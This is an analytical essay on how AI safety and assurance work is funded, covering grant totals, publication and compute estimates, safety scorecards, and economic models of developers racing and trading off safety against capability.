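# How funding competition and budget constraints shape the resourcing of AI safety and assurance work

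## What counts as safety and assurance work, and where does its money come from?

AI safety is a field of research and engineering that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. People work on it in AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes. AI assurance is a related field that involves testing AI systems and inspecting the companies behind them, so that outsiders can judge how far to trust both. The money for this work comes from AI companies' own budgets, philanthropic donors, governments, and fees from the companies being assessed.

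Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if its performance on a broad set of ability tests is no more than twelve months behind the best available. Besides staff and cash, these companies need compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and study models. They ration compute internally much as they ration money, so a fully staffed safety team can still be unable to run its experiments.

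### Capability, safety and assurance

Capability work is research, engineering and computing used to make AI systems more powerful or useful, such as training a larger model so that it writes better software.

Safety work is research and engineering meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to behave as people intend), safeguards, monitoring, and security against misuse. For example, an engineer might train a model to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent, then test it with trick prompts to find gaps in its refusals.

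Assurance is evaluation, testing, audit or inspection that gives others grounds to trust or distrust claims about a system or its developer. A developer learns something from testing its own model, but outsiders have only its word for the result. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its practices. Brundage and colleagues cite two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release and found safety problems, which the developers dealt with before launch.

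How reliable such a verdict is depends on what the assessor could see. An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send the model inputs and study the outputs, while one with "white-box" access can also examine the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. In the prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), the lowest of four ratings means that the assessor had too little access to do the evaluation. One such rating at any stage of a system's life reduces the overall rating to the lowest, so a developer that withholds access cannot get a good overall rating.

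### Two hard cases

Companies train their models to follow instructions, and this work fits under either safety or product development. A model that does what its user meant is less likely to do damage by misunderstanding, and it is also a better product.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure the overlap. Ren and colleagues combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ability tests into a single capability score for each model, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on tests that researchers use for alignment with human preferences. The correlation, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.787 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the alignment tests looked much like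 two more ability tests. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, and they report "business alignment" as a harsher name for this kind of alignment.

The models in that study are now old, and a correlation between test scores cannot show what a given training run was for. The same training methods can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which the two tests hardly measure. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers a more useful criterion, which is whether the work improves safety relative to general capability. A technique that makes a model harder to misuse without changing its ability would meet this criterion, but a larger model that follows instructions better because it understands more would not.

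This strict criterion is useful for studying funding because it picks out the work that customers might not pay for, and they will already pay for whatever makes the product better. One can object that it is too strict, since *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety measures advance capability or depend on it. Companies do not have to keep their accounts this way, which is one reason spending on safety is hard to measure.

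Cybersecurity is also hard to classify, because the same measures can protect both the developer and the public. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the developer loses expensive property, and the public faces a powerful system in the hands of people who may remove its safeguards. Guarding customers' billing records is ordinary business security, while stopping criminals from using a model to plan attacks is safety work under the definition above. Protecting the weights falls between the two, so anyone reporting a total for safety spending has to state whether it is included.

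The market for security checks shows some sign of this split. Brundage and colleagues write that conventional security audits, such as penetration tests (in which hired specialists try to break in), are mature and widely used, while outside assessment of AI-specific protections is far less developed. Companies may first buy the security their customers ask about, or conventional auditing may have had longer to develop.

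### The four channels

Within companies, executives set the safety budget under pressure from boards and investors, and managers below them divide the compute. The company provides salaries, compute and the time of staff with inside knowledge of the models. In return, it gets fewer embarrassing product failures, fewer lawsuits, and some standing with regulators and recruits. Executives can also commit in advance to a spending floor, a rule or pledge that a minimum share of a budget or of compute goes to safety.

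Commercial motives may affect which safety topics companies study as well as how much safety research they do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that company laboratories neglect harms from products already in use, and points to lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The lawsuits are much weaker evidence about how the companies divide their research budgets than about the alleged harm.

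In **philanthropy**, wealthy donors and the staff of their foundations decide what to fund. They expect no financial return, but they get progress on a problem they care about and a say in what the field studies. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists Macroscopic Ventures, SFF (the Survival and Flourishing Fund) and Schmidt Sciences among current funders. Most of this support is cash, and it pays for more than experiments. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a non-profit research organisation's plans for fellowships for more than 20 people a year, a third annual workshop in addition to the existing two, and a team to work with governments on ways of verifying developers' safety claims. Donors who fund such training and meetings are trying to raise the field's absorptive capacity, the amount of new money it can spend well given its people, compute and organisations.

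Ministers, legislators and officials decide how government money is spent, and they answer to voters. Funding safety and assurance work helps them protect the public and build their own expertise, so they don't have to rely on what companies tell them. National security also influences their choices. Brundage and colleagues observe that government evaluators often specialise in risks that match national priorities. Governments can give research grants, employ testers directly or lend public compute. They can also legally require companies to spend their own money on this work, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary.

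**Fees from assessed companies.** Under the client-pays model, the developer being assessed chooses and pays its assessor and decides the terms of the work. In return, it may learn of a fault before it causes an incident, and it gets a finding it can show to customers, insurers or a court. However, an assessor may be lenient with a client it wants to keep.

Brundage and colleagues report that assessment organisations generally rely on a combination of philanthropy and company payments. Even an evaluator that takes no fee usually needs support from the developer, much of it in-kind funding, which means compute, model credits, access or staff time instead of cash. A budget that records only cash therefore doesn't show the evaluator's dependence on the developer. A donor can pay an evaluator's salaries, but only the developer can let the evaluator test an unreleased model, and developers grant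 such access at their own discretion.

### Why safety work tends to run short

Economists have a standard explanation for why useful things go unfunded, and it needs three ideas.

A budget constraint is a limit on money, compute or staff, which means that using more for one purpose leaves less for others. For example, if a developer uses processors for a week to test a model's safeguards, it cannot use them that week to train the next model.

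An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. Factory smoke is the textbook example, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many potential harms from AI to environmental pollution because society may bear them instead of the developer. Safety work creates a positive externality, since the developer pays for it and other people are spared harm.

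A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A stable climate is an example. A published method for finding hidden faults in a model comes close, because any company can apply it and the public is safer whichever company does. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish this knowledge from the resources that produce it. Compute, research funds and skilled people are rival and excludable, so whoever supplies them gives up some other use for them, while everyone shares the results. This encourages free riding, in which each company or country waits for another to provide the resources.

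Some invented numbers show how the ideas combine. Suppose a safety project costs a developer 10, saves that developer 4 in accidents and lawsuits, and saves everyone else 30. Society would gain 34 for an outlay of 10. The developer would lose 6, so it leaves the project alone. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which applies the argument to the tests that measure AI ability, represents the share of the value that a funder captures by α, a number below 1. A project that costs *C* and is worth *V* to society repays its private funder only if

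α*V* > *C*.

In the example α is 4/34, or about 0.12, and the project fails by a wide margin.

If the developer's own saving rises from 4 to 12, the safety project makes a profit, and a developer with an unlimited budget would fund it. But a developer with a limited budget would still choose a capability project if it could earn 20 with the same engineers and processors. An externality lowers the private return on safety work, and a budget constraint raises the return that any project needs to get funded. *The Benchmark Ceiling* adds that, at least for tests, the problem grows as AI improves, because stronger models need harder questions while the funder still collects only a fraction of the value.

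This implies that companies will spend money on the safety they can sell and too little on the rest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model of a supply chain, where one provider trains a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over its access fee. The firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Because a firm's extra training benefits only that firm and gives it an edge over its rivals, competition generally pushes the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider's safety work benefits every firm, but the fees do not fully compensate it for that benefit, so it may invest less than would maximise either industry profit or the wider welfare of the market. The analysis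 covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, and excludes catastrophes, where outsiders presumably bear a larger share of the harm.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts the risk of a shared disaster among the reasons to expect companies to underinvest in safety. An accident at one company might ruin the reputation of all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. That gives each a selfish reason to want safety everywhere, which could reduce the underinvestment, but every company would like the others to pay for preventing the accident. He adds that safety research resembles basic science, with high upfront costs and results that spill over to competitors.

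The argument is a prediction. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* based its concern on economic principles and studies of other industries because direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking. The argument also applies to donors and governments. They can pay for benefits that no company would capture, but their budgets are limited too, and each can wait for another to pay.

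### Three kinds of competition

"Competition for funding" can mean rivalry between developers, between safety organisations or between assessors, and the effects differ.

Frontier developers compete for customers and investors, and a common fear is that they will cut safety to save time and compute. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes in arguing for joint safety research. Competition could also encourage safety if buyers preferred safer products and could recognise them, but at present they often can't tell which products are safer. Brundage and colleagues warn that less careful companies can make the same claims as careful ones at lower cost, and they propose audits partly to make the difference visible.

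Safety organisations compete for grants from foundations and government agencies. Non-profit research groups depend on these grants because they have few paying customers. The competition determines which safety questions get studied and by whom, but it does not by itself move money between safety and capability work, because donors have already set the grant budget aside for safety.

Assessors compete for clients, and where the client chooses, an assessor can win the contract through greater expertise, a lower price or more leniency. Perhaps only the client's managers know which of these decided it. A shortage of assessors probably reduces this competition for now. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI, and evaluators already have to choose which systems to examine, based partly on how risky the systems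 seem and partly on how much the evaluators expect to learn. But even evaluators with plenty of work still depend on developers for permission to test the next model.

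## How much is spent on safety compared with capability?

No frontier developer appears to have published an audited figure for its safety spending. Company accounts group costs under broad headings such as research and development, sales, or computing, and auditors check those totals. A safety researcher's salary and the cost of training the next model both normally count as research and development. R&D World reports that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, which presumably includes both kinds of work. The Indian Express, in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, reports that the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, also lists $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure over the same six months. Neither number shows how much went to safety. To certify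 a safety total, an auditor would first need a rule for hard cases such as instruction-following and weight security, and accounting standards don't supply one.

Outsiders therefore rely on substitutes such as grant totals, publication counts, headcounts, shares of compute and scorecards. Wikis and forum posts sometimes give dollar figures for company safety budgets, but a figure without a source is only a lead to check and does not belong in a total.

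### Grants

Philanthropic grants are the easiest part of safety spending to count, because many foundations publish lists of them. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, hosted by the donation platform Manifund and last updated on 1 November 2026, combines these lists with estimates for funders that publish less. Its 2025 figures total $566 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million (72%), Longview Philanthropy for $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $35 million, Macroscopic for $30 million, and four smaller funders for the remaining $32 million.

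Some of this money may be counted twice. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, which has its own row in the table. The identifiable overlaps are small, but there are larger doubts about Coefficient's row. It includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, some of which may have gone to dangers other than AI. However, Coefficient's public database is incomplete. It shows $324.3 million for the main AI fund in 2025, while Coefficient says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and building up the field. The database's 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund also fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks this autumn, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

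Some of these errors raise the total and others lower it, so it is hard to say whether $566 million is too high or too low as a count of private grants. As a measure of all safety spending it is certainly too low, because it leaves out government spending and whatever the companies spend on their own safety staff and compute.

The bulletin's figures for expected giving in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times as much. That total is much less reliable. Coefficient's $1 billion is an allocation for catastrophic risks of all kinds, Macroscopic's "up to $100m" covers all its focus areas, and Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

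### Publications

Companies do publish research, and anyone can count it. In January, for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the topic was safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over the years.

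According to Finke, people in AI safety circles commonly rank Anthropic first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines in a tie, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, and finally the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The counts covered only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they fitted this ranking poorly. OpenAI's safety share was rising, while Google DeepMind's was lower but also rising slightly. Anthropic's had fallen so steadily that Finke thinks someone judging only by current output might rank it equal with OpenAI.

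Finke had many doubts about this. The method counts every publication as one unit, so a short product announcement weighs as much as two years of research. A paper in an index also differs from a post on a company's front page, which makes Google DeepMind hard to compare with the other two. Anthropic's decline might mean only that its product teams had started to publish more. In the version cross-posted to a discussion forum, Finke added that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and said the study accurately measures something whose connection to the real question is doubtful.

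Readers of the forum version found further problems. One pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where it publishes much of its safety work, and Finke agreed to include the blog in a second version. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share regardless of how it divides its work on language models.

The same reader made a more basic objection: companies keep most of their capability research on language models secret but are often willing to publish safety research. Suppose a company runs 80 capability projects and 20 safety projects, and publishes 10 of the first and 15 of the second. Safety would make up 60% of its publications but only 20% of its projects. Finke had expected successful capability results to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that frontier developers rarely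 share them at all. If the reader is right, publication counts exaggerate companies' safety effort, probably by a lot, and the error grows as a company becomes more secretive. A rising curve like OpenAI's could then reflect more safety research or less openness about everything else.

Counts of the whole research literature avoid some of this, since universities have less reason to hide their results. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a machine-learning model to identify safety articles in a large database of scholarly work. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated in April 2024 that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research, and that annual output grew by 315% over the period. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later counted about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023 and still called safety a small fraction of research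 in both the United States and China. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2024.

The 2% figure is too high or too low depending on the question. ETO says there is no authoritative definition of safety research, so it wrote its own, which is very broad. The clusters it found include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and methods for explaining a model's decisions. Much of that work is valuable but has little to do with preventing serious harm from frontier systems, so a stricter definition would give a smaller share. The figure is also old, and output is growing so quickly that safety's share is likely higher today.

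The total used to calculate ETO's share is also too broad to represent capability research. If 30,000 articles are 2%, the total is about 1.5 million, and "all research into AI" includes many applications, such as software for reading X-rays, that do nothing to advance frontier models. The count also omits unpublished company research. ETO's share measures what scholars write about, which is a poor guide to spending because a theoretical paper may cost a few months of one person's salary, while an experiment on a frontier model can cost millions in compute.

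### People

Headcounts, like budgets, depend on what is counted as safety work. The usual method is to list the organisations in the field and estimate from their staff pages how many people at each work on safety. Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred full-time evaluators is a lower bound for the field, because it leaves out alignment researchers, most security staff, and people who work on policy.

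The funder bulletin shows how much headcounts depend on the counting rule. Coefficient Giving has 217 staff, of whom 119 work on grants, 43 of them on teams that focus on AI. The bulletin lists 75 full-time equivalents for AI safety at Coefficient because it assigns the AI teams a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff. Both figures are defensible, but the second is 74% higher. Readers can also misread the column, whose entries total about 140. It counts the people who give the money away and excludes the researchers who receive it.

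The same choice of whom to count would be harder inside a frontier developer. A company could count only its alignment researchers, or add the engineers who build safeguards, the staff who investigate misuse and the security team. A company that wants to look careful has reason to choose the wider list. Outsiders who rely on job titles will tend to undercount, because they miss engineers who spend half their week on safety. Headcounts also ignore compute, since a researcher with thousands of processors counts the same as one with a laptop.

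### Compute

Compute would be the most informative measure for the companies, but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) notes that they rarely disclose how they divide it. Public data don't show what share of compute any developer devotes to safety, and the best available figures are one level less detailed.

Those numbers come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute that year, $1.8 billion for running models for users (known as inference), and $1 billion for research compute, whose cost was spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the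 line between training and research, Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

Epoch then estimated that about $500 million of this, a tenth of the total, paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5. It multiplied the likely number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price, or worked back from the amount of calculation a model needed. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and basic research, and includes any compute for OpenAI's safety research.

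These figures could be off. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. If OpenAI spread its research compute over three years instead of two, the research and development total would be $6 billion. The estimates also measure spending, not computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, so a dollar of research compute tends to buy less computation. This presumably applies to safety experiments too, so a safety team's share of spending would overstate its share of computation.

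Denain and Wu made the same estimate for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Even companies that disclose their finances to investors may therefore give only one total for research compute. Outsiders can estimate the training portion because a released model offers clues to what it cost. Safety experiments leave no comparable evidence, so only the developers could report safety's portion, and they have an interest in how it looks.

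If companies did publish the share of compute they use for safety, readers would need to know whether it was a share of research and development compute or of all compute. If OpenAI had used $250 million of compute for safety in 2024, that would have been 5% of its research and development compute but only 3.7% of its total, which also includes the compute that served users. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how compute is divided between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking extra safety compute from the customers' portion leaves the pace of capability research unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers longer to prepare for them. Safety's share of total compute could rise by the same amount in both cases, so the share alone cannot show whether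 a company has slowed its capability work.

### Scorecards

Scorecards try to judge the companies' conduct directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

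Finke calls the index a much better version of the publication count. It is broader and restores Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but it measures something different. None of the 37 indicators has a title that refers to budgets, staff numbers or compute. The closest are "Technical AI Safety Research" and "Supporting External Safety Research", and the survey includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The index reports no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is some evidence about resources at the bottom of the table. Higher up, grades don't show how much a company spends, because publishing a whistleblowing policy raises the score and costs almost nothing, while an expensive research programme that the company keeps private earns little credit.

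According to the index, Z.ai's rating largely reflects China's regulatory environment, not leadership by the company. As a guide to safety spending, the grades therefore probably overstate the efforts of companies that disclose a lot or operate under strict rules. They are more useful for comparing what companies have promised and disclosed.

### Turning grants into a ratio

People often want a single ratio of safety to capability spending, and they are most likely to use the grant total for safety. Choosing a figure for capability is harder. A common choice is the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which was about $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. Grants of $566 million are 0.14% of that, or $1 for every $724.

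Capital spending is a poor measure of spending on capability work. It pays for buildings and equipment that last for years, whereas the grants are a single year's giving. The four companies also use their data centres for other work, including ordinary cloud services, and Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Some of the chips will also run safety experiments.

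Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research compute is a better basis for the comparison. It projects $9 billion for 2025, the same year as the grants, which equal 6.3% of that amount. This changes the ratio by a factor of about 45, although the safety figure is the same. The total compute figure in the table is derived from a separate Epoch AI finding that OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 was roughly triple its 2025 budget.

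| What the $566 million of 2025 grants is compared with | Amount | Grants as a share | Spending per dollar of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of four technology firms, 2025 | $410 billion | 0.14% | $724 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2025 | about $17 billion | 3.4% | $29 |
| OpenAI's research and development compute, 2025 (projected) | $9 billion | 6.3% | $16 |
| OpenAI's research and development compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 11% | $9 |
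| OpenAI's final training runs for released models, 2024 | about $0.5 billion | 113% | $0.88 |

The last row compares a whole field's giving with one narrow cost at one company in a different year. Its arithmetic is correct, but it would support the absurd claim that the world spends more on AI safety than on training frontier models. The research-only rows have part of the same problem. OpenAI is one developer among several, and compute excludes salaries, so 6.3% greatly overstates safety spending relative to capability spending across the industry. If the five largest developers had each used $9 billion of research compute in 2025, an illustrative guess, the share would drop to 1.3%.

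A widely circulated ratio of 10,000 to 1 in favour of capability fits none of these comparisons. Against $410 billion of capital spending, it would mean that safety received $41 million in 2025, but Coefficient Giving's listed grants alone were ten times that. Against the bulletin's safety total, it would require capability spending of $5.7 trillion. The ratio could hold for a narrow kind of safety work, such as research on controlling systems more intelligent than people, or for an earlier year with far smaller grants. Without a date and a definition for each side, nobody can check it, and it shouldn't be used in an argument about budgets.

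Comparisons over time are somewhat more reliable, provided the method stays fixed. Expected grants for 2026 are a little more than three times those of 2025, while OpenAI's compute budget has roughly tripled. On these figures, the grants would equal 3.7% of OpenAI's compute budget in 2026, up from 3.4% in 2025, so they would grow only slightly faster than one company's compute budget. Anthropic's compute spending is also growing quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as all the 2025 grants in about five days, though much of the money pays for serving customers.

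All of these ratios leave out the companies' own safety work, which may well be the largest item. If the five developers used 1.3% of their illustrative $45 billion of research compute for safety, that would equal all the grants in the bulletin's 2025 column combined. At 5% it would be $2.25 billion, about four times the grants, excluding salaries. The true share could be below or above this range, and a shift of one or two percentage points would change total safety spending by more than most donors' decisions do.

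## Why might competition between developers reduce safety spending?

Many people assume that competition keeps developers' own safety budgets small. A developer that spends more on safety releases its next model later or makes it weaker, and a rival takes its customers. Each developer therefore spends less than it would without rivals, even though all of them might prefer that everyone spent more. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem. If every developer cuts safety spending, each keeps roughly the same competitive position but has a riskier product.

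Researchers have built mathematical models of the race between AI developers because they cannot rerun the industry with fewer competitors to see whether safety budgets rise. The models contain no data on what companies spend, but they show what must be true for competition to reduce safety, and some of those conditions are doubtful.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, cited by most of the later work, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

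A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working system and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working system, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The number μ represents how much skill matters. When μ is large, the teams differ so much in ability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

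Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one where the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

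*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
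| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

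The 2013 result about information depends on the teams choosing only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and the prospect that a rival will see and respond can keep both slow. If firms hide their internal capabilities until release, a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before the other notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the 2013 result is probably a poor guide to whether they should disclose more.

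### Splitting a budget

In the 2013 model, teams have no budget, and more safety sets a team back in the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) addresses funding more directly, with competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance. It computes the equilibria numerically, but an invented example with the same kind of choice can be solved by hand.

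Suppose *n* equal firms each have a budget of 1. A firm spends *x* on capability and 1 − *x* on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total capability spending, and if it wins, its system is safe with probability 1 − *x*. The firm gets 1 if it wins safely, *a* if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster.

Start with every firm spending the same *x*, and let one firm move a small amount ε from safety to capability. Total capability spending was *nx*, so the firm's chance of winning rises by ε(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*). Winning in place of a rival is worth (1 − *x*)(1 − *a*) to it. The cost is the extra risk ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the firm would have won anyway. In equilibrium the two are equal:

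(*n* − 1)(1 − *x*)(1 − *a*) / (*n*²*x*) = 1/*n*

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)(1 − *a*) / (*n* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *a*)).

If a firm gets nothing when a rival wins (*a* = 0), the safety share is 0.67 with two firms and 0.56 with five. If a rival's safe win is worth half as much as the firm's own (*a* = 0.5), the shares rise to 0.80 and 0.71. The chance of disaster, *x*, is one minus the safety share, so with *a* = 0 it is 33% for two firms and 44% for five.

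These shares are far higher than anyone would guess for a real developer. Capability spending in the example only helps a firm beat its rivals, while real capability work also produces things people want to buy. If the firms in the example could all fix *x* together, they would choose almost zero, since a common level doesn't affect who wins. Only the direction of the changes is informative, and even that depends on the assumptions.

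One of these is how strongly capability spending affects who wins. With *a* = 0, the safety share in the example never falls below one half, however many firms join, because a firm that doubles its capability spending only doubles its odds against each rival. If the chance of winning instead depends on the square of capability spending, so that a lead counts for more, the safety share drops to 0.50 with two firms and 0.38 with five. Starting from two firms, this change lowers the safety share more than adding three competitors does.

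Another assumption is that all firms calculate in the same way, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives some reason to doubt. It compares people with language models in an idealised race where unsafe development pays more in every round but raises a company's risk of losing everything at the end. The human players varied more than the models.

The example also makes two important assumptions, that a firm's recklessness matters only if it wins and that safety spending doesn't help it win.

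### More rivals or a bigger prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

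A year earlier, one of the three, Polborn (2025), had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* finds that adding a second competitor creates the danger but adding more reduces it, at least when players value winning much less than they fear disaster.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about which firms can cause a disaster. In the budget example, a reckless firm causes harm only if it wins. With more rivals it wins less often, so its recklessness adds less to the risk of disaster. In Polborn's model, every firm's system goes into use, and the least cautious firm sets the risk for everyone. A firm that loosens its safeguards then faces the full extra danger however many rivals it has. But the resulting gain in its chance of winning shrinks as rivals are added, in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*²,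 which is 0.25 with two firms and 0.16 with five. Frontier developers all release their systems, which is closer to Polborn's model. This weakens the common claim that more developers means less safety.

There is more agreement that a prize for winning weakens caution. Polborn shows that if a technical lead is decisive enough, all players cut their restrictions to the minimum, even when each values victory very little compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of the effect. In Gan's model, three developers each choose how much compute to use for capability research. Each goes faster than it would under a common limit because it ignores the danger its speed creates for the others and hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early.

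Gan's main scenario takes its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Removing the reward for arriving early closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit if it is the first force removed, but only 39% if it is the second, for an average of 65%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the average falls to 44%. The reward clearly matters in this model, but Gan assumed that developers race and set the strength of the contest so that they would spend half their compute on research. The result therefore can't be evidence that real developers race.

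Developers' own exposure to disaster gives them a reason not to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and selfish firms hold back without government orders. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be an equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explores a similar possibility for countries.

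These newer papers are about the speed of development more than the size of safety budgets. Gan fixes safety at 5% of compute, so when his developers race, they take the extra research compute from what would otherwise serve customers. Fudenberg and Koh assume safety advances at a constant rate whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race between two powers, also takes the rate of safety learning as given and leaves investment in safety research to companion work. A company could race in this way without cutting its safety budget, but its safety staff would have fewer months to work in.

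The claim that competition lowers safety's share of the budget comes from models in which firms divide a fixed amount between safety and capability, so that more spending on one means less on the other. A fixed amount is a plausible assumption for compute in the short run, but less so for the funds of a company that can raise billions from investors.

### How better safety methods can lead to more risk

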